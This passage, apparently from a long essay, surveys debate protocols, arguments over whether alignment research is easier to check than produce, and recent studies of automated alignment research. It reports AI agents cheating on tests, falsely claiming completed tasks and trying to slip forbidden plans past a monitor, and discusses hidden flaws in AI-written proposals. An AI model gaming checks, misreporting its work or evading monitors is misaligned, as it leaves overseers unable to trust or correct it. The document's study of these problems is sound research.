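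Alice can lower the sensitivity ρ by splitting a claim into fewer parts, but she then needs more rounds. If she split the range of possible factors of RSA-2048 in two each time, ρ would be only 2, but she would need about 1,024 rounds, and the guaranteed chance of catching her would be 1 in 2^1024. A protocol therefore has to limit both ρ and the number of rounds.

Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question, whereas the prover–estimator theorem concerns averages over many questions. They also prove that no protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts can do much better. To be right 90% of the time, a checker needs at least 0.8 × ρ^d verdicts, assuming the final claims are all different questions, which is about 776,000 for the last row of the table. The stability condition is therefore unavoidable within this model.

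The same limit applies to some methods without a second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses a single prover, and one version of its method works only for robust tasks, as does the rewinding protocol described earlier. Li and colleagues show that robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. A task that tolerates 30% wrong answers has a ρ of at most about 3.3.

Mathematical proofs are about as unstable as arguments can be, since one false step can invalidate the whole. But a program such as Lean's kernel can check every step, so nobody has to rely on checking a sample of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring formal proofs for mathematical claims and using debate for claims that rest on uncertain evidence. That would still leave out long arguments where every step matters and only a person can judge the steps, as in some legal contracts.

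In 2025, before the correction to the theorem, Brown-Cohen and Irving said that stable arguments exist whenever there is enough independent evidence. Under the corrected definition, an argument with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100 however much evidence supports each step. To have a lower ρ, it would need several separate routes to its conclusion.

### Criticism and a first experiment

Barnes praised the technical work but said it shouldn't change anyone's view of the problem much. A judge could always block obfuscated arguments by rejecting every argument that might contain a hidden flaw. The difficulty she and Christiano had described was doing so without also rejecting honest arguments, and she said the new protocol didn't solve their original examples. Irving agreed with much of this. Jacob Pfau, a researcher who has worked with Irving, replied that the result could still change the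 views of many people, who might not have known that dishonest arguments could be defeated with reasonable effort.

Barnes wants a protocol that detects whether the debaters could have found a flaw if one existed. In the RSA-2048 example, mathematicians can quickly judge a proposed step in the proof of a primality test, but not whether a range contains a factor. A judge who could reliably recognise this difference could treat Bob's failure to find a flaw as good evidence that the proof is sound, but would know that it is worthless as evidence about the range.

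Irving also acknowledged that the theory assumes two debaters with similar abilities, such as copies of one model. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to locate the flaw when Bob can't, and the guarantee no longer applies.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with prover–estimator debate on questions about long texts. They used small Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights, and larger models judged the final claims. The training largely failed. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-weight model, the smaller claims drifted from the original one, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50% even though it had the text.

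Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and how models learn, rather than just the models' size, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Their smallest prover barely changed during training, and the 8-billion-weight model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training, so neither result shows much about what a capable model would learn. They also kept the debates short and included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. Elasky and colleagues got better results from debates about programs and puzzles, but they didn't test the problem of hard-to-find flaws either.

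Pfau has proposed a test that would come closer. Two models would debate whether a textbook uses a particular theorem to prove another. The debaters would see the textbook's proof, but the judge would not. The dishonest debater could offer a different, valid proof, so checking each step would not expose the lie. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and researchers could see how often such arguments are stable.

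## The dispute over whether alignment research is easier to check than to do

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people want, and it includes the search for protocols that can handle hidden flaws. Many alignment researchers hope to hand most of this work over to AI. If people can recognise good alignment research that they couldn't have produced themselves, they can ask AI systems for a lot of research and use only what is good. Otherwise, they may rely on research that is wrong.

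In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk he gave while leading alignment research at OpenAI, Leike (2023) argued that evaluation is generally easier than generation. Sports fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and people can choose a smartphone they like without being able to build one. A programmer told which line of a program fails, and on which input, can confirm the bug much faster than they could have found it.

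Leike conceded that cryptography has exceptions to the principle that checking is easier than doing. For example, encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption. He also thought writing your own signature was easier than telling whether a scribble is yours. He was more concerned with whether the principle held for the things people care about. An audience member then pointed out that digital signatures fit the principle, since anyone can check one but only the key's owner can make one. Leike then claimed that the principle holds for academic research, including alignment research.

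He proposed extending people's judgement in levels. At level one, people can judge the AI's work unaided. At level two, they need help from an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks, which might point out possible bugs in a large program, for example. Level-two alignment research would contain no flaw that people could confirm once somebody pointed it out. This is weaker than having no flaw, because an obfuscated argument also meets the condition if nobody can point to the faulty step.

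Leike himself raised the main objection, that an AI system rewarded for convincing proposals may produce ones with deep flaws that people can't find. He said a core difficulty is knowing which tasks people could trust AI with. But he added that people would be in trouble anyway if alignment research weren't easier to evaluate than to generate. Nobody with a good idea could convince anyone else of it, so everyone would have to come up with it independently.

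This shows that people can pass good ideas on, but the people receiving them usually have some trust in the author. When Leike made the same point in an online discussion in 2022, another participant replied that a human author's mistakes are mostly honest. Nobody has selected those mistakes for getting past a reviewer, whereas training might select an AI system's mistakes that way.

In that discussion Leike doubted the strong version of his claim, that people can reliably avoid accepting bad proposals. He was more optimistic about a weaker version, that people with AI assistance would be better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

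### How long the reviewer has

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued in the same discussion that most convincing proposals would be wrong. He expected only a tiny fraction of the possible ten-page documents that look like good alignment proposals to a reviewer to be right, because being right is a further, complicated requirement. Another participant offered an illustration in which 2^200 texts are convincing and 2^100 of them are correct, so a convincing text picked at random has a 1 in 2^100 chance of being correct.

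Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, replied that the same count would apply to proposals written by people, for which he thought its conclusion was only partly true. Wentworth answered that human authors can examine their own reasoning as well as the finished text. The count also assumes that an AI system picks at random among convincing texts. Training doesn't work like that, though it may still favour convincing texts over correct ones.

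Christiano thought the outcome depends on how good the review is. He thought fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work when the review is short, but expected the reverse in a long review with well-informed critics looking for holes. Neither he nor Wentworth had measurements to settle this.

Christiano also thought it was clearly easier to recognise a good cipher than to design one, and to recognise an attack than to invent one. One participant offered AES, a standard cipher, as a counterexample. Designing AES may have taken about a tenth of the effort spent learning what makes a cipher good, including discovering the attacks it has to resist. Nobody can still prove that AES is secure. The tenth is a guess, but RSA has a similar imbalance, since a computer can make a key in moments and mathematicians have spent nearly fifty years working out how long a key needs to be.

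### Programs that halt and piles of sand

Wentworth also disputed the general principle that checking is easier than doing in 2022. He chose an example from outside NP, since NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it halts.

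Christiano replied with an analogy. Someone asked to make a pile of sand more than six inches tall can make one of twelve inches. If they deliver one of 6.0000001 inches, the customer would need very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall" to check it, but can just ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts can refuse one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, and ask for one that obviously halts.

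Several commenters said that Wentworth had compared making one clear instance with judging all instances. Judging one clear instance is easy too, because a program with no loops or recursion always halts. To make the tasks comparable, one commenter wrote, the writer would have to produce every program that halts. (A computer can list them one after another, but it would never finish.)

The same commenter thought semiprimes were a better example. They are easy to make, but as far as anyone knows, someone given only the number would have to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. This difficulty disappears if the maker also supplies the primes. A customer can insist on evidence and send back anything unclear, so the halting example doesn't show that delegation fails.

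Wentworth replied that checking becomes hard when the producer may be trying to fool the checker, or when a claim covers every possible input. He said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure. Christiano agreed that security holes are hard to find, but said that a correct report of one is easy to confirm, by attacking the program if necessary. He asked for an example of a hole that is hard to confirm even after someone explains it. Wentworth said people would rarely notice such examples. He took the unreliability of juries as a sign that people often can't follow a valid criticism of a lawyer's argument. Christiano answered that researchers could look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. He had looked at entries in a contest for hiding malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could quickly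 recognise the tricks once someone pointed them out.

Confirming every reported flaw doesn't show that none are left. If an assistant reports ten bugs, and reports no more once the programmer has fixed them, the program may be sound or the assistant may have missed something. Two years earlier, Christiano had helped to describe a similar case, a false argument that RSA-2048 is prime, in which everyone can know that a step is wrong without anyone being able to say which.

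### Buyers who don't know what to look for

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, expects people who delegate alignment research to miss defects in the work they get, because they don't fully understand what they want or what to examine. He compares this to shopping. If he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he writes, he would usually find a defect that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He hadn't known to look for it when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. In a comment, he gives the example of neck pain from a badly placed screen. The screen looks fine, and its owner bends to see it without noticing, so it takes some effort to work out what is causing the pain.

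Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that Wentworth was arguing against the claim that checking is easy, when the actual claim is that checking is easier than producing. Hidden defects in a fridge matter to that comparison only if building a better fridge would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter wrote that they could tell that a water bottle didn't leak but had no idea how to make one. Mark Xu, who had worked with Christiano, said that Christiano doesn't think checking is generally easy and thinks, for example, that it is hard to tell whether a job applicant is good.

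Shah was right about the comparison between checking and doing, but it may not be the comparison that matters for alignment. Someone can be far better at judging fridges than at building them and still buy one that catches fire. Wentworth replied to Xu that even one property of an AI system that people couldn't check would be enough to block delegation if their survival depended on it.

Wentworth also said that most practical problems, such as choosing the best fridge for him, lie outside NP. A commenter replied that choosing a fridge isn't the kind of problem complexity theory classifies. Nobody has written down what "best for him" means, so a faster computer wouldn't help.

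### Yudkowsky's claim about decisive outputs

In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that no AI output that people could check would be powerful enough to save the world. He argues that a plan, for example, has its real consequences only after affecting a vast number of things nobody can trace, so people can't judge those consequences by inspecting the plan. Mathematics is only a partial counterexample, because the proof checker Lean can verify a proof that no person understands but can't predict what will happen if someone carries out a plan.

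Yudkowsky's claim is about decisive outputs, while Leike wants help with research, which people could receive and check in smaller pieces. Yudkowsky's claim is also hard to establish, because he would have to show that no suitable output exists. In the copy of the list published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, he makes a separate argument about time. He allows that people might manage alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he expects them not to get those retries, because they will have to succeed on the "first critical try".

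### Four questions that the dispute runs together

These arguments concern different obstacles to checking. The table separates them, and compares finding factors with two claims that something is safe.

| | "These are the prime factors of N" | "Nobody can factor this key" | "This method will align a more capable AI system" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a precise criterion? | Yes, the numbers must be prime and multiply to N | Only for a stated amount of computing and time | No, researchers have to rely on indirect measures |
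| Does it matter if the producer wants to mislead? | No, wrong factors fail whoever supplies them | Yes, the producer could choose weak primes or keep a copy | Yes, a proposal could contain a deliberately hidden flaw |
| Do errors appear in time? | Yes, before anyone uses the factors | Perhaps not until someone has read old messages | Perhaps not until the system has done serious harm |
| Does the checker know what to look for? | Yes | Only for known weaknesses | Only for known kinds of failure |

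Factoring is at the favourable end of every row, so it is a poor guide to the rest of the dispute. The security of a key is a much closer comparison. Like Wentworth's buyer, the owners of the faulty printer keys described earlier did not know about the fault until a researcher who knew what to look for examined the keys.

The obstacles can also occur separately. The halting problem has a precise criterion and is hard because the checker has to work for every program. A buyer can miss a defect even if the manufacturer is honest. Leike's sports fans have clear rules and an immediate result, which alignment researchers lack.

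### Misleading research from honest systems

One of Shah's arguments would be strong if the producer's honesty were the only problem. Suppose people have AI systems twice as capable as themselves and need to align systems four times as capable. If they have failed to align the first systems, further research by people alone probably won't save them, but if they have succeeded, using those systems for alignment research improves their chances.

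In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a case that this argument leaves out, in which the first AI systems aren't scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own) but their research contains serious mistakes that neither they nor people notice. The team, from the UK's AI Security Institute, includes Irving and Pfau, whose work on debate appears above.

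A task is called crisp if it has clear criteria for success, and fuzzy if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but alignment also involves fuzzy tasks on which people's judgement is systematically wrong. Researchers can't safely put a dangerous system in a position to do harm and see what happens, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests. Someone then has to judge what the results imply about the system's behaviour in the real world.

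Someone also has to combine the results. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 20%, even if each paper stated its uncertainty correctly. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI-written papers to share more errors than human ones, because copies of a model have the same weights and training.

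They also expect these errors to be harder to spot, because training on people's approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the others. AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers won't think to look for them. For example, an AI building an evaluation might name a file "scheming_test.py", which could tell the model under test what the researchers are looking for.

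Other sciences have recovered from bad judgement because later experiments exposed it. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium they thought carried light, after decades of believing in it. But a wrong assessment of an AI system could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the error. Bowkis and colleagues base their argument on these features of alignment research and don't measure how often such errors occur. They cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed 29%. This dishonesty is easy to catch because the tasks are impossible, but a reviewer of real research wouldn't have that advantage.

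### Anthropic's automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI systems do alignment research that programs and other models could score. For each of ten failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small language model. They followed a loop:

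1. An agent read earlier results, chose a training method and wrote it up before seeing any scores.
2. A monitor checked that the code followed the rules and matched the description.
3. The agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared the result.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of these scores, which discouraged them from concentrating on the easiest benchmark. A method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and 20% on another would score 40% overall, while one that left any benchmark unimproved would score zero.

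The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark hidden from the agents and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They did better than the untrained model in nearly all the simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the researchers had up to eight hours to write an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score.

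The study reported cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format or tried to get a forbidden plan past the monitor. None of the methods the study reported came from this cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 was both the agent and the judge of which suspected cases were real, so the 2.4% includes only cheating that one copy of the model confirmed in others.

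In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released model. The score is encouraging for the plan to use one model to align its successor, but Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of test.

The study shows that AI systems can do useful alignment research when somebody has already built a good measure of success, much as Wei's law would predict. No person had to judge whether a clever argument was right, so the study provides little evidence about whether people can do so. Someone must also still decide what better benchmark scores imply about a deployed system, which is the step that Bowkis and colleagues worry about. Anthropic's blog version has a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate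 Alignment Failures*, which omits the important qualification "well-characterized".

### Two papers their reviewers rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on research that has no ready-made score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data has changed. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each question, plus GPUs for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

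The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments, but reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments and drawn conclusions that the evidence didn't support. One reviewer, David Africa, called the experiments and choices of method "bizarre". A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

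The agents could also consult a separate AI reviewer. It never recommended accepting a draft, and it raised many of the same criticisms as the experts. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that current models judge AI research better than they produce it. They also caution that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Another AI reviewing tool did recommend accepting early drafts.

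The experts needed days to review work on questions they had spent months answering, which fits the idea that checking is easier. But they had already done the research, whereas Leike hopes people can judge research they couldn't have done. The flaws were also fairly plain, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to disguise them. The study doesn't show whether the experts would have caught a subtle error in a convincing paper, or recognised a good paper that took an unfamiliar approach.

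The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers. The reviewers were also co-authors of the study, and some of the co-authors are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this. The rejections are good evidence about how these agents did on these two questions, but weak evidence about what later models will be able to do.

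### Planting errors to test the checkers

In his talk, Leike described a more direct test. Researchers take an AI system's answer and put a subtle flaw into a copy of it. Each evaluator sees either the original or the flawed copy, with or without help from an AI assistant, and judges whether it contains a flaw. The researchers can tell whether the evaluator is right because they planted the flaw. OpenAI had already tried something similar with summaries, and people found more flaws when they could read criticisms written by a model.

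Bowkis and colleagues suggest doing this with a whole body of research. One team would get an AI system to hide errors in it, and another would try to find them. They also suggest asking non-experts to evaluate work that experts can judge reliably. This would test whether people can evaluate research beyond their own ability, at least up to the experts' level.

A member of Leike's audience pointed out that planting flaws may leave traces of the editing, and that an evaluator could learn to spot those traces instead of the flaws. Leike agreed that the planted flaws would have to resemble the ones AI systems make naturally, and said this could be hard to arrange.
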